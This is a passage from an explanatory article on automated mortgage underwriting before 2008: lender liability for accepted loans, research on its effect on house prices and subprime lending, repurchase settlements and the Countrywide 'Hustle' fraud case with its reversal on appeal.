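| Who bears the $28,000 loss | Fannie Mae, unless it finds that the approval broke its guidelines | Fannie Mae | The lender |

In the first case, the lender's liability depends on whether Fannie Mae's reviewer agrees that the savings were a good enough reason to approve the loan. If so, Fannie Mae keeps the loss, because the lender never promised that the borrower would repay. If not, Fannie Mae can make the lender buy the loan back. This is a matter of judgment on which reasonable people could disagree, and the reviewer already knows that the borrower defaulted.

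In the second case, the lender does not have to defend the high ratio. Desktop Underwriter accepted it, so Fannie Mae bears the loss even if every experienced underwriter would have refused the loan.

The lender loses in the third case even if the borrower fooled its entire staff, because the waiver depends on whether the data are true, not on who knew they were false. The conditions also don't depend on the cause of the default. Fannie Mae could still demand a repurchase if the borrower stopped paying because of an illness that would have ruined a household with a genuine $4,000 income.

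For an FHA loan, the dispute would be about insurance. In the first case, the FHA could question the underwriter's diligence. In the second, no underwriter would have had to certify a review of the borrower's credit. In the third, the FHA could question the lender's certificate about the data.

Automated approval therefore made the lender responsible for the accuracy of the data it entered instead of the quality of its judgment. That responsibility belonged to the firm, because the loan officer was not a party to the sale contract. A commission of 0.5 percent on this loan would have been only $500. An employer could dismiss an officer who had entered a false income, and anyone who lied deliberately risked prosecution, but an officer who had been careless would not ordinarily owe Fannie Mae anything.

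For loans to veterans, the 1998 form required the lender to list any agents who had gathered information for it and to accept responsibility for their "omissions, errors, or acts".

### Why the formula's owner should bear its errors

The lender could not examine the formula or choose the cutoff, so it would have been unfair to let Freddie Mac's managers take on more risk and then charge lenders for the extra defaults. If Freddie Mac bore those losses, it also had a reason to correct the model.

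Akerlof's argument about used cars also supports this arrangement, in which each side guaranteed the part of the decision it could check more easily. The lender had met the borrower, or at least dealt with someone who had, so it could find out more easily than a distant buyer whether the income was real. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac knew far more than lenders did about how their models worked.

The FHA's early program fit this principle less well, because the FHA insured the loans but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supplied the formulas. HUD acknowledged in 2003 that only the developers knew the algorithms, although the FHA had been choosing the cutoffs since 1998. TOTAL gave the FHA control of the formula.

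Fannie Mae has since applied the same reasoning to some of the data. Under its 2025 terms, if its validation service confirms a borrower's income, Fannie Mae will not enforce the lender's promises about the income calculation or the integrity of the data in the verification report. The lender must still investigate any conflicting information.

### Why lenders had less reason to look further

Suppose a loan officer hears from a real estate agent that the borrower's employer may close next year. The income on the application is still accurate, and the system has no field for rumors. A lender that had promised the borrower was a good risk would have some reason to call and check. A lender with an "accept" from the system could lose the sale by calling, and would bear none of the loss from a default if it kept quiet and had met the other conditions.

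The FHA required lenders to resubmit a loan when they learned of any change that would hurt the borrower's ability to repay. But a lender could comply without actively looking for such changes.

Passmore and Sparks had a model of how lenders could use private information against the buyers of their loans. All the loans in the model have already passed the buyer's credit test. The lender's expected return on keeping one is:

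expected return = (1 − q) × r + q × d

Here q is the probability of default, r is the interest rate, and d is the return on a loan that defaults. Suppose the rate is 8 percent and a loan that defaults returns −20 percent. A loan with a 1 percent chance of default has an expected return of 7.72 percent, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected return of 5.2 percent. If the lender can get the equivalent of 7 percent by selling either loan, it will keep the safer one and sell the riskier one.

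The model concerns selling loans in general, but keeping the best loans and selling the rest is less risky for a lender when the investor waives the lender's promise about the borrower's creditworthiness. This strategy was mainly available to banks, because a mortgage company that sold nearly all its loans could not keep the best ones. The problem with such a company was instead that it gained little from learning which borrowers were safer.

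Loan buyers had some defenses. Passmore and Sparks quote Fannie Mae's chairman, Jim Johnson, who warned mortgage bankers that the loans they sold to Fannie Mae had to resemble the rest of their conventional lending. If the loans were much riskier, he said, Fannie Mae would have to conclude that lenders had picked the riskier loans to sell to it. Comparing loans this way could reveal a pattern across thousands of them, but not what a loan officer had heard about one borrower.

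Originators could also learn which risky loans a system would accept. A witness told the House Oversight Committee that Freddie Mac knew originators were putting subprime loans through Loan Prospector "to see what would stick", and that it had never intended the system for that use. The waiver did not protect an originator who falsified the data, but Freddie Mac would bear the loss if the data were true and the model underestimated the risk.

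The promise about data gave lenders a strong reason to check a borrower's income, provided they expected to still be in business when they had to pay for mistakes. *Reps and Warranties* describes buyers who doubted that insolvent savings and loans could honor their promises and demanded that part of the purchase price be held in escrow. *Representations and Warranties*, a later chapter on why such promises failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, argues that they "will not have teeth" unless regulators also require lenders to hold enough capital and build reserves in good times.

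A mortgage company might make 700 loans of $100,000 in a year, about the volume of the small lender HUD's researchers visited. If 5 percent of them default and turn out to be based on false incomes, the company must buy back 35 loans. At $98,000 each, the buybacks take about $3.4 million in cash before the company can recover anything from the houses. If it doesn't have the money, Fannie Mae bears the loss.

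## What happened as automated approvals expanded before 2008?

From 1994, Freddie Mac's system accepted larger mortgages than the manual guidelines normally allowed on the same income. Fannie Mae's system began applying similar rules about three years later. Subprime lenders, which served borrowers with weak credit, then adopted automated underwriting, using their own programs and rules. Economists have much better evidence on what the software contributed at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae than at subprime lenders.

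### Bigger loans on the same income

Under the manual guidelines, a household earning $4,000 a month could normally spend up to $1,440, or 36 percent of its income, on debt payments. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 report that Loan Prospector had accepted ratios as high as 72 percent. At that ratio, the same household would pay $2,880 a month and have $1,120 left for taxes, food and everything else.

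Approvals at such ratios were unusual. In the early years, borrowers with very high ratios generally needed a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings to compensate. But a ceiling of 72 percent would restrict hardly any applicants. In 2018, the first year for which lenders reported the ratio to the government, only about 7 percent of applications had ratios above 60 percent. About 58 percent had ratios above 36 percent, so the old guideline would have been an obstacle for most applicants that year.

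By 1999, both companies were buying loans with high ratios made to a much broader range of borrowers. They also bought such loans from some large lenders that used other underwriting systems, so the looser limits spread beyond Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector.

Lenders had good reason to accept borrowers with high debt-to-income ratios, because the ratio at the start of a loan only weakly predicts default. But a formula that rates one loan at a time does not account for how lending affects house prices. If most lenders use such a formula, many buyers can borrow more and bid more for the same houses, which may push prices up. The next buyers then need larger loans to buy the same homes. Economists disagree about how much this happened.

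### Comparing the first users of each system

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at the same time, but until about 1997 only Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules. If lending then grew faster among the Loan Prospector lenders, the likely cause was the new rules rather than automation itself.

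Most lenders chose the system of the company they already sold to, which makes it less likely that aggressive lenders skewed this comparison by choosing Loan Prospector for its leniency. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan got very similar results when they used sales from 1992 to predict each lender's choice.

Federal data from those years don't include the debt-to-income ratio, so they used the size of the loan relative to the borrower's annual income. They estimated the connection for a borrower who made a 20 percent down payment and paid 8 percent interest, with average property taxes and insurance:

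debt-to-income ratio = other debts as a percentage of income + 11 × (loan ÷ annual income)

Payments on a loan of 2.5 times the borrower's income therefore take up 27.5 percent of that income. If other debts take another 8.5 percent, the total is 36 percent, the old guideline. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan counted any loan above 2.5 times income as high.

They looked at home-purchase loans from 1992 to 1996, comparing loans made in the same year and ZIP code to the same type of buyer in the same quarter of the income distribution. After the first group adopted Loan Prospector, its share of high loans rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the other group. The average share was 22 percent, so this was an increase of about 10 percent. The average loan grew by about 5 percent of the borrower's annual income, or $2,400 for a household earning $48,000 a year.

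The increase was no larger for low-income borrowers than for others. It was close to zero for government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, which had to meet other rules whatever Loan Prospector recommended. This supports the claim that the system's rules caused the increase, because a lender that had simply become more aggressive would probably have made those loans larger too.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated the share of each ZIP code's 1993 loans that came from lenders that later used Loan Prospector. An increase in that share of 4.4 percentage points, a typical difference between ZIP codes (one standard deviation), raised house prices by about 1.8 percent by 1996. Before the system arrived, prices had not moved differently in ZIP codes with higher shares.

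Early use of Desktop Underwriter, which automated the old rules, had no statistically significant effect on house prices. Looser rules, rather than automation alone, therefore seem to have raised prices in the mid-1990s.

### From ZIP codes to the whole country

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also estimated that, if later users of the systems affected prices in the same way, the systems could account for 16 percent growth in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. They call the assumptions behind this figure strong. Lenders in one town can draw on money from the whole country when they relax their rules, but if lenders everywhere do so at once, interest rates may rise and reduce the effect on prices, unless the supply of mortgage money also grows.

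Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, concluded that the new standards could explain over two-thirds of the rise in real house prices from 1993 to 2002. Their January 2025 summary put the share at more than half, and the 2026 revision says only that the systems could have had an important effect.

| Version | Increase in high loan-to-income lending | House price effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Implied growth in national house prices |
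|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 30% | 1 percentage point by 1997 | 23%, 1993–2002 |
| January 2025 | 18% | 1.5 percentage points by 1997 | 24%, 1993–2002 |
| 2026 revision | 10% | 1.8% by 1996 | 16%, 1993–2005 |

In the latest version, the estimated effect on lending is two-thirds smaller than in the earlier versions, but the estimated effect on local prices is larger. Part of that increase comes from a change in the measure of exposure, whose standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points in the earlier versions. The latest results also imply that a 1 percent increase in the average loan-to-income ratio raises house prices by 0.43 percent, somewhat more than in the other studies Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite. The local price increase is therefore fairly well supported, but its exact size is uncertain, and the national figure is more uncertain.

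They also found that house prices moved more closely together in counties whose lenders used the same system. This makes sense because a change to the system's rules reached all of its users at once. By raising its accept rate, as it did between the versions it tested, Freddie Mac could relax standards at thousands of lenders without having to persuade their underwriters.

### The case for optimism about house prices

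Foote and colleagues approached the question by asking who borrowed more. For each year, they estimated how the size of a new mortgage varied with the borrower's income:

log(loan) = α + β × log(income)

The coefficient β measures how steeply loan size rises with household income. If β is 1, a household with twice the income takes out a loan twice as large on average. The table uses two invented households to show how β would change under two causes of a lending boom.

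| | Loan to household earning $40,000 | Loan to household earning $80,000 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | $80,000 | $160,000 | 1.00 |
| Lenders relax a limit that held back only the poorer household | $100,000 | $160,000 | 0.68 |
| Both households expect house prices to rise | $100,000 | $200,000 | 1.00 |

Foote and colleagues used federal lending data from 1990 onward and a national survey with about 35,000 recent home buyers. The survey was a valuable check because incomes on mortgage applications became less reliable during the boom. By one estimate they cite, applications overstated income by 15 to 20 percent in 2005 and 2006. To correct for this in the lending data, they used the median income of the borrower's neighborhood.

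In both sources, β fell during the 1990s but did not keep falling during the boom of the 2000s, when the average loan grew at every income level. Foote and colleagues conclude that technology relaxed income limits in the 1990s, and they attribute the later boom to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

They also found evidence in who bought homes that lenders had come to care less about current income. Such a change should mainly benefit people who expect to earn much more later, such as young college graduates. After 1994, homeownership rose sharply among households headed by people aged 25 to 29 with at least some college education, but barely changed among less educated households of the same age.

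In a 2018 version of their paper, Foote and colleagues wrote that the technology did not greatly affect house prices. But they thought it might have allowed the later boom to grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on their optimism.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan object that this conclusion relied partly on prices not having grown faster in low-income areas during the 1990s. If the new rules helped borrowers at all income levels, they would not be expected to raise prices faster in low-income areas. They add that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the systems immediately, when most took several years.

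The first objection also weakens the argument about the 2000s. If lenders relax limits for everyone, loans can grow at every income level and leave β unchanged, just as they would if everyone became optimistic. The pattern of borrowing alone cannot distinguish looser limits from optimism.

However, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's finding that the rules helped all income groups about equally does not explain why β fell in the 1990s. Their lending data end in 1996, when a borrower with a high ratio usually still needed a large down payment or savings. Poorer borrowers may have gained more once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dropped that requirement. Government programs for low-income buyers may also have contributed, but Foote and colleagues doubt that they explain most of the change, because β stayed low after the programs' goals had shifted.

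Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have the more direct evidence on prices in the 1990s, because they compared places where more lenders had adopted the new rules with places where fewer had. But they have not shown that the systems caused the boom of the 2000s. In their 2024 draft, they took no position on why prices rose after 2002, and reported that the places most exposed to Loan Prospector had an earlier boom rather than a bigger one.

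### Subprime lenders buy their own software

Subprime lenders at first showed little interest in Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, which seemed less suitable for high-risk borrowers. Edward and Michael Jones, a father and son in Austin, Texas, designed a program called LendTech for this market. Don't Mess With Taxes' *Subprime lending, brought to you by Texas* (2007), a summary of a *New York Times* article, reports that their company, Arc Systems, counted the large subprime lender First Franklin as a customer by 1999. By 2005, First Franklin was processing 50,000 applications a month. By the time of the article, lenders had used LendTech to make $450 billion in subprime loans.

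If an underwriter needed 40 minutes for each file, 50,000 applications would take about 33,000 hours, or a month's work for some 200 people. A large lender could have hired that many, but it would have had to find and train them, and brokers would have waited longer for answers.

The Real Deal's *Subprime's own HAL 9000*, another summary of the article, says that automated underwriting reportedly produced as much as 40 percent of all subprime loans. This figure seems to cover all such software, not just LendTech. At least 60 percent of subprime loans were therefore made without automated underwriting, so software cannot fully explain the bad ones. Comparing default rates on automated and manually approved subprime loans would be more informative, but neither summary does this.

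Subprime lenders also had no common standard to automate. According to a study published by HUD, their rules varied from lender to lender, unlike those for prime loans. A borrower approved by one subprime lender therefore might not have met another's standards.

Calculated Risk (2007), in *Housing*, quotes Nicolas Retsinas, a Harvard professor who had once run the FHA, as saying that automated underwriting "put the credit score on such a pedestal" that lenders lost sight of whether borrowers' income was real. He also said that down payments had mattered a lot before automation, but that lenders had recently decided they didn't need them.

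This criticism applies more to how some lenders used automation than to the main systems' formulas. Freddie Mac had named the borrower's equity as one of Loan Prospector's three most important factors, so its developers had considered the down payment. But a formula that includes the down payment can still approve a borrower who puts down almost nothing if the people who set the cutoff allow it.

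Loan buyers also used the new software. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Lehman to Use ARC AU to Buy Subprime, Alt A* describes a deal in which the investment bank Lehman Brothers would use a program from Arc Systems to speed up its checks on loans. "Alt-A" loans fell between prime and subprime, and often went to borrowers with good credit scores who did not fully document their income. If the lender and the buyer rate a loan with similar software, the buyer's check is less useful because it is likely to miss the same problems.

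### Stretching the main systems

Other originators ran large or poorly documented loans through Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, even though neither system was designed for such loans. Tanta, the former underwriter, explained that almost every lender and broker had cheap access to these two systems. Countrywide and GMAC-RFC had developed more suitable software, but they generally expected to buy any loan that a lender put through it. Competing investors had no software to offer because it was very expensive to develop, so they accepted approvals from the two main systems and added their own rules.

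Fannie Mae then offered Custom DU, a version of Desktop Underwriter for loans it could not buy. Lenders could change product rules such as the maximum loan size and the documents required. Tanta worried that investors knew too little about the formula to tell whether these changes were compatible with it. For example, a lender could raise the maximum loan size while the formula still treated down payments as it did for smaller loans.

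Fannie Mae's statisticians had tested the formula on the loans Fannie Mae bought, but with Custom DU, lenders chose new settings and other investors took the risk. Tanta wrote in March 2007 that Custom DU was still fairly new, so it probably played a smaller part in the boom than the improvised combinations that came before it.

Better-matched software did not solve the problem either. Tanta noted that Countrywide and GMAC-RFC were reporting trouble with their own Alt-A loans, and suggested that a system for such loans might be harder to build than everyone had thought. Developers needed records of how similar loans had performed, but many of these products were too new to have long ones. According to HUD, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had entered the subprime market cautiously, mostly choosing its better loans while they collected the data they needed to predict defaults.

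### Borrowers on either side of 620

Lenders may also have had less reason to check loans carefully if they could easily sell them. Most subprime lenders relied on securitization, in which a firm pools many loans and sells investors the right to the payments. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested whether securitization made lenders check loans less carefully.

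The test compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but Keys and colleagues argued that investors followed a rule of thumb and bought loans above 620 much more readily. A lender was therefore more likely to have to keep a loan to someone who scored 619, and had more reason to investigate that borrower. If easy sales made lenders careless, borrowers just above 620 would default more often than those just below it, despite their slightly better scores.

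In a 2008 research summary, Keys and colleagues reported that loans that were easier to securitize defaulted about 20 percent more often than the others, although the borrowers and loan terms looked similar. For example, if 10 percent of the loans just below the cutoff for easier securitization defaulted, about 12 percent of those just above it did. They found this pattern only where "soft information" mattered, meaning information that does not fit easily into a form, such as a loan officer's impression of how secure the borrower's job is.

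In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman offer another explanation for the same pattern, arguing that lenders adopted the cutoff because of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting guidelines. In his 1995 letter, Michael Stamper of Freddie Mac had told lenders to review borrowers below 620 with particular care. A lender that followed this advice would catch more bad loans just below the cutoff than just above it, however easily it could sell loans on either side.

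The two explanations make different predictions about loans outside the securitized pools that Keys and colleagues had studied. If easy sales caused the difference in defaults, the share of loans that lenders securitized should jump at 620 too. Bubb and Kaufman found cutoffs where the number of loans and the default rate jumped but the securitization rate did not. They concluded in 2014 that researchers could not use these cutoffs to measure whether securitization made lenders careless.

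Their objection is strong because it explains both the jump in defaults and the choice of 620, but it does not show that securitization was harmless. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) studied loans that banks had kept as well as loans they had sold. They still found an effect on the screening of low-documentation subprime loans, and linked it to both how many loans lenders securitized and how quickly.

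Both sides agree that lenders screened borrowers below 620 more carefully, and that this reduced defaults. This qualifies the finding from Freddie Mac's tests that underwriters reviewing finished files could not tell good loans from bad. People could apparently still prevent defaults by investigating borrowers, even if they were poor at weighing the facts already in a file.

### What the models left out

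A statistical model is fitted to loans that lenders have already screened. If the lenders used information that the model leaves out, its predictions depend on lenders continuing to use that information. Rajan, Seru and Vig argued in 2015 that models of mortgage default failed for this reason when lenders stopped collecting such information.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score, down payment and debts. Ninety have secure jobs and a 3 percent risk of default, while ten work for struggling employers and have a 30 percent risk. At first, a loan officer calls the employers and turns down those ten. Three percent of the approved loans default, so a model fitted to those loans predicts a 3 percent risk for anyone with these characteristics.

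Then the lender decides that the model is accurate and the calls are a waste of time. It approves all 100 applicants, and the average risk becomes:

0.9 × 3 percent + 0.1 × 30 percent = 5.7 percent

The model still predicts 3 percent, but defaults nearly double even though the applicants, the formula and the data entered are unchanged.

Developers can correct the model once they have results from the new loans, but this takes time. Rising house prices delay the correction further, since a borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan. The lender then sees few defaults and may conclude that it was right to stop calling. When prices fall, such a borrower can no longer repay the loan so easily by selling, and the lender finds out that the calls had been useful.

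In this example, lenders dropped the check because the software was accurate. Lenders who sold their loans had another reason to drop it, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relieved them of responsibility for the credit judgment on accepted loans.

### The savings that Countrywide left out

Countrywide's subprime unit reportedly kept useful information out of its software. Morgenson (2007) reported in the *New York Times* article *Inside the Countrywide Lending Spree* that, until September 2006, sales staff could not enter a borrower's cash reserves in the program that determined which type of loan the borrower qualified for. She cited a company document and a former employee.

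Savings make a borrower less likely to default and usually help to secure a lower interest rate, so a program that ignored them would make some borrowers look riskier than they were. According to the former sales representative, Countrywide had set up the program this way so that staff would pitch more expensive loans. Countrywide's spokesman declined to answer Morgenson's questions. The company ended the practice as part of a campaign called "Do the Right Thing".

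If the account is accurate, this program overstated borrowers' risk, rather than approving them too easily, and led them to more expensive loans, which are harder to repay. The sales representative told Morgenson that a borrower with a credit score of 620 and a 10 percent down payment would have paid $1,829 a month on a $275,000 FHA loan, but $2,387 on Countrywide's subprime loan. For a household earning $6,000 a month, the difference would raise the share of income going to the mortgage from 30 percent to 40 percent.

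Brokers had a financial reason to recommend more expensive loans. Former brokers said that Countrywide paid a commission of 0.5 percent on subprime loans and 0.2 percent on Alt-A loans, or $1,000 and $400 on a $200,000 loan. A sales representative said that adding a three-year penalty for early repayment earned an extra 1 percent, or $2,000 on a loan of that size. Countrywide also made more on subprime loans. Its filings show that in 2004 it made 3.64 percent on the subprime loans it sold, compared with 0.93 percent on prime loans.

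Much of this evidence comes from former employees and brokers, some of them anonymous, but Countrywide's own product list is harder to dispute. As late as July 2007, the company would lend $500,000 to a borrower with a credit score of 500 if the loan was no more than 70 percent of the home's value. The borrower could have been 90 days late on the mortgage twice in the past year. An underwriter who followed the list would have approved that loan, just as a computer would.

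### Software, commissions and managers

Inside Mortgage Finance's *Underwriting Technology Eyed as Both Cause and Cure for Subprime Problems* (2007) reported that some observers considered the technology a significant factor in encouraging risky subprime loans. Richard Bitner, a former subprime lender, agreed that its impact was substantial. But his main example in HousingWire was GMAC-RFC's long time limit for credit reports, which he thought might be the worst risk policy in that company's history. Managers chose that limit and could have set a shorter one with the same software.

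The early history of Desktop Underwriter is the best evidence that automation did not have to loosen lending. For about two years, lenders used it to apply Fannie Mae's old rules, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no significant effect on house prices. No similar experiment exists for subprime lending, where companies adopted new software, new products and looser rules all within the same years.

The timing also suggests that software was not the main cause in the prime market. In *Mortgage Market Turmoil* (2009), the Senate Banking Committee's record of a March 2007 hearing, chairman Christopher Dodd said regulators had told the committee that they first noticed credit standards deteriorating in late 2003. By then, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been buying more than half of their loans through automated systems for about three years.

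Managers' decisions about rules and products therefore probably did more damage than automation. Managers decided how much risk to accept, which documents not to require and what to pay brokers for. Commissions rewarded staff for finding borrowers who would take the most profitable loans. Neither problem depended on automation, since people approved many of the subprime loans.

The software still gave those decisions a wider effect. A manager who relaxed a rule in a central program could change the outcome of thousands of applications the same day, without hiring underwriters or convincing experienced ones that the new loans were sound. Underwriters might have slowed this lending by objecting, but sales staff could sometimes bypass them, as they reportedly did at American Home Mortgage.

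## Who was held to account for the loans that failed?

After house prices fell, lending firms, rather than their employees, mostly answered for bad loans, by buying them back or paying settlements. The government also tried to punish an executive for how her division had approved loans, but its 2013 jury victory was overturned on appeal in 2016. New rules for loan officers and lenders changed who had to answer for a loan, but few addressed how automated processes were designed.

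### Billions in repurchase demands

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac usually did not examine loans before buying them, so their "principal defense" was the right to make lenders buy back defective ones, according to *Evaluation of FHFA's Oversight of Freddie Mac's Repurchase Settlement* (2011), a report by the inspector general's office at their regulator (FHFA-OIG). The government had taken control of both companies in September 2008, and the Treasury had put more than $162 billion into them by mid-2011, so each repurchase moved a loss from taxpayers back to a lender.

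Freddie Mac reviewed 250,833 foreclosed loans between 2005 and July 2010 and asked lenders to buy back 59,514 of them, or 24 percent, according to FHFA-OIG's *Follow-up on Freddie Mac's Loan Repurchase Process* (2012). By September 2010, lenders had paid for 35,569 of those, about 60 percent.

Grounds for a demand included fraud, inaccurate data, missing documents, arithmetic mistakes, unsupported property values, and insufficient income or assets. Most of these concern the facts in a file, for which lenders remained liable even after an "accept". The figures do not separate loans that a system accepted from loans that underwriters approved by hand, so they cannot show which kind Freddie Mac returned more often.

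Many lenders escaped review altogether. Freddie Mac mainly checked loans that had run into trouble within two years. An early default is more likely to reflect a mistake in the original approval, but during the boom many borrowers had loans with low introductory interest rates and defaulted when the rates rose later. FHFA-OIG estimated that Freddie Mac had left more than 300,000 failed loans from 2004 to 2007 unreviewed, on which borrowers owed about $50 billion. Freddie Mac's senior managers also chose not to return a meaningful number of loans that broke the lenders' promises, partly to stay on good terms with the lenders.

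At the end of 2010, Bank of America agreed to pay the two companies $2.87 billion. Freddie Mac's share was $1.35 billion, which settled most past and future claims on 787,000 loans from Countrywide, a lender that Bank of America had bought in 2008. The payment averaged about $1,700 per loan, defective or not. An examiner at the regulator had warned months earlier that Freddie Mac's two-year rule could cost it billions, but FHFA-OIG found that senior officials had not tested this concern before approving the deal. Freddie Mac later widened its reviews, and FHFA-OIG expected this to recover another $2.2 billion to $3.4 billion from lenders.

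Lenders successfully disputed many repurchase demands. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made $76.4 billion in demands and withdrew 37.3 percent of them, or about $28 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *New GSE Disclosures Show Lenders Bought Back Nearly Half of Repurchase Demands*. The two companies finished reviewing their pre-crisis loans at the end of 2013 with a last round of settlements, according to the same publication's *Fannie, Freddie Complete Pre-Financial Crisis Repurchase Reviews, End 2013 With Settlements* (2014).

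The company that owned the lender at the time of the settlement paid for it. Bank of America had bought Countrywide, so its shareholders paid for loans that Countrywide's staff had approved. The settlements did not require anyone to identify the employees who had made the mistakes.

### The High Speed Swim Lane

A lawsuit over one Countrywide division did concern individual employees. The division, Full Spectrum Lending, made subprime loans until that market collapsed in 2007. Countrywide then turned it into a prime lender that would sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in August 2007 the division introduced a faster process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or "the Hustle". Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, was in charge.

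The *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015), by the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, gives the most detailed account. It defends the verdict the government won and cites trial evidence throughout, but it presents only the government's side. The table shows how the division handled a prime loan that CLUES, Countrywide's underwriting program, had accepted.

| Task | Before the Hustle | Under the Hustle |
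|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's data | Clerk | Loan processor |
| Rate the credit risk | CLUES | CLUES |
| Check the data | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Clear the conditions | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
| Approve the loan for closing | Underwriter | The same loan processor |

Countrywide left the software's job unchanged but removed the second person, who had checked that the data were accurate. If a processor typed $4,000 as the income of a borrower who earned $3,600, only that same processor would now compare the figure with the pay stub.

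Countrywide extended the process to riskier loans, including some for which borrowers stated their income without proving it. A processor then had to decide whether a stated income, such as $9,000 a month, was plausible for the borrower's job. Experienced underwriters had made that judgment before, and CLUES could not make it. The division let processors do this work without basic underwriter training. When it later started training them to review files, too few passed, so it relaxed the requirements.

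The division also changed how it paid processors. Mairone suspended a penalty that had cut their pay if their files scored badly for quality, and the division introduced bonuses for speed and for the number of loans closed, with a target of 30 loans per processor per month. One guiding principle was "Loans Move Forward, Never Backward". When Edward O'Donnell, an employee who objected repeatedly, forwarded Mairone a complaint that the company no longer cared about quality and would "just fund everything and worry about it later", she replied, "sounds like it may work."

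Countrywide's own reviewers found problems early. They flagged more than 40 percent of the pilot loans as high risk, and in the fall of 2007 they found defects in over 90 percent of the files they checked before closing. Managers dismissed the defects as trivial process errors, and some may have been. In November, Mairone ordered that quality reports go only to her. She also ended the practice of telling processors about their errors and dropped the mandatory checklists that showed them how to do underwriting tasks.

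Reviews after closing checked for more serious defects. The first results for early 2008 showed material defects in about 30 percent of the division's loans of the kind it sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, more than twice the rate in other Countrywide divisions. The industry standard was 4 percent. The division then ran contests that rewarded staff for getting these findings overturned.

Countrywide sold the two companies at least 28,882 Hustle loans before it ended the program in May 2008. An underwriter working for the government reviewed a random sample and judged 43 percent materially defective, which would mean about 12,400 defective loans in all.

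That figure does not prove that removing underwriters caused the defects. Countrywide wanted to show the jury that loans it had made by other processes were just as bad, but the trial judge excluded the evidence. The government argued that the comparison was irrelevant, because having sold other bad loans does not excuse a seller for misdescribing these. The comparison would still have been the best evidence of what the underwriters had contributed, though the government may have been right on the law. The internal reviews suggest that underwriters had prevented some defects, but at about the same time the division's staff had also stopped facing a penalty for poor quality and started earning bonuses for speed.

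### The verdict and the reversal

O'Donnell sued in February 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. The government joined the case, and in January 2013 it added Mairone as a defendant. The judge dismissed the False Claims Act claims but let the government continue under a 1989 banking law that sets civil penalties for mail or wire fraud affecting a federally insured bank.

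The government accused Mairone, division president Greg Lumsden and the division's chief credit officer, Cliff Kitashima, of intending to defraud the buyers but, of the three, sued only Mairone. Under the judge's instructions, the jury could find Countrywide liable only if at least one of them had taken part in the fraud with that intent. The company's liability therefore depended on what particular managers had known, which had not mattered for repurchases.

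In October 2013, the jury found the bank and Mairone liable. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, later ordered the bank to pay $1.27 billion and Mairone to pay $1 million. Her lawyer called her a scapegoat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BofA ordered to pay $1.3 billion over Countrywide lending program* (2014). Rakoff refused to overturn the verdict in *Memorandum Order* (2015), writing that the division had made the loans at great speed and "at such disregard for quality assurance" that the result was virtually certain.

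In May 2016, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the judgment in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* It held that the government had proved at most a deliberate breach of contract. Fraud requires a false statement made with the intent to deceive, but the only statements the government relied on were promises in Countrywide's sale contracts that its loans would be of "investment quality". Countrywide had signed those contracts before the alleged scheme began.

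Suppose a lender signs such a contract in January and means to keep it. In August its managers adopt a faster process, and in September they deliver loans they know to be bad without commenting on their quality. Under the court's rule, this is a breach of contract. It would be fraud if the lender had signed in January with no intention of keeping its promise, or if someone had sent the buyer a false quality report in September.

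The government replied that Countrywide had in effect repeated its promise every time it sold a loan. The contracts said each loan would be of investment quality "as of" the date of transfer, but the judges read this phrase as setting when the loan had to meet that standard, not when Countrywide made the promise. They noted that none of the three executives had negotiated or signed the contracts, or spoken to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac about the loans.

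The judges also pointed out that the contracts already contained a remedy. Countrywide had agreed either to deliver good loans or to buy back bad ones. They reasoned that if every deliberate breach counted as fraud, any company that knowingly broke a contract and used the mail or a telephone to do it could face a criminal charge.

The judges had to accept the government's evidence for the purposes of the appeal, so they assumed that the executives had known the loans were bad and sold them anyway. They did not decide whether staying silent can be fraud when a seller has a duty to speak, because the trial judge had not put that theory to the jury.

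The law firm Davis Polk (2016) noted that the government could still win such cases by showing that the company intended fraud when it signed the contract, or made new false statements when it broke the contract. Both are hard to prove against a manager like Mairone, because large lenders sell loans for years under contracts that other people signed, and a manager who redesigns the approval process may never need to tell the buyer anything. The lender still has to buy back the bad loans, but that duty doesn't extend to the manager.

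### Signing for government-insured loans

Lenders that made FHA loans were easier to sue for fraud because they signed a new certificate for each loan they wanted the government to insure. The appeals judges had distinguished the Hustle from cases where a company sent false certifications while carrying out a contract. A lender that knowingly or recklessly signs a false certificate can also be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

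Flagstar Bank, a Michigan lender, agreed in February 2012 to pay $132.8 million in one of the government's cases over FHA loans. Its underwriters had certified that they personally reviewed loan files, but the bank admitted that assistants without the authority to approve FHA loans had done part of the work. The government also alleged that Flagstar paid staff extra for exceeding daily quotas.

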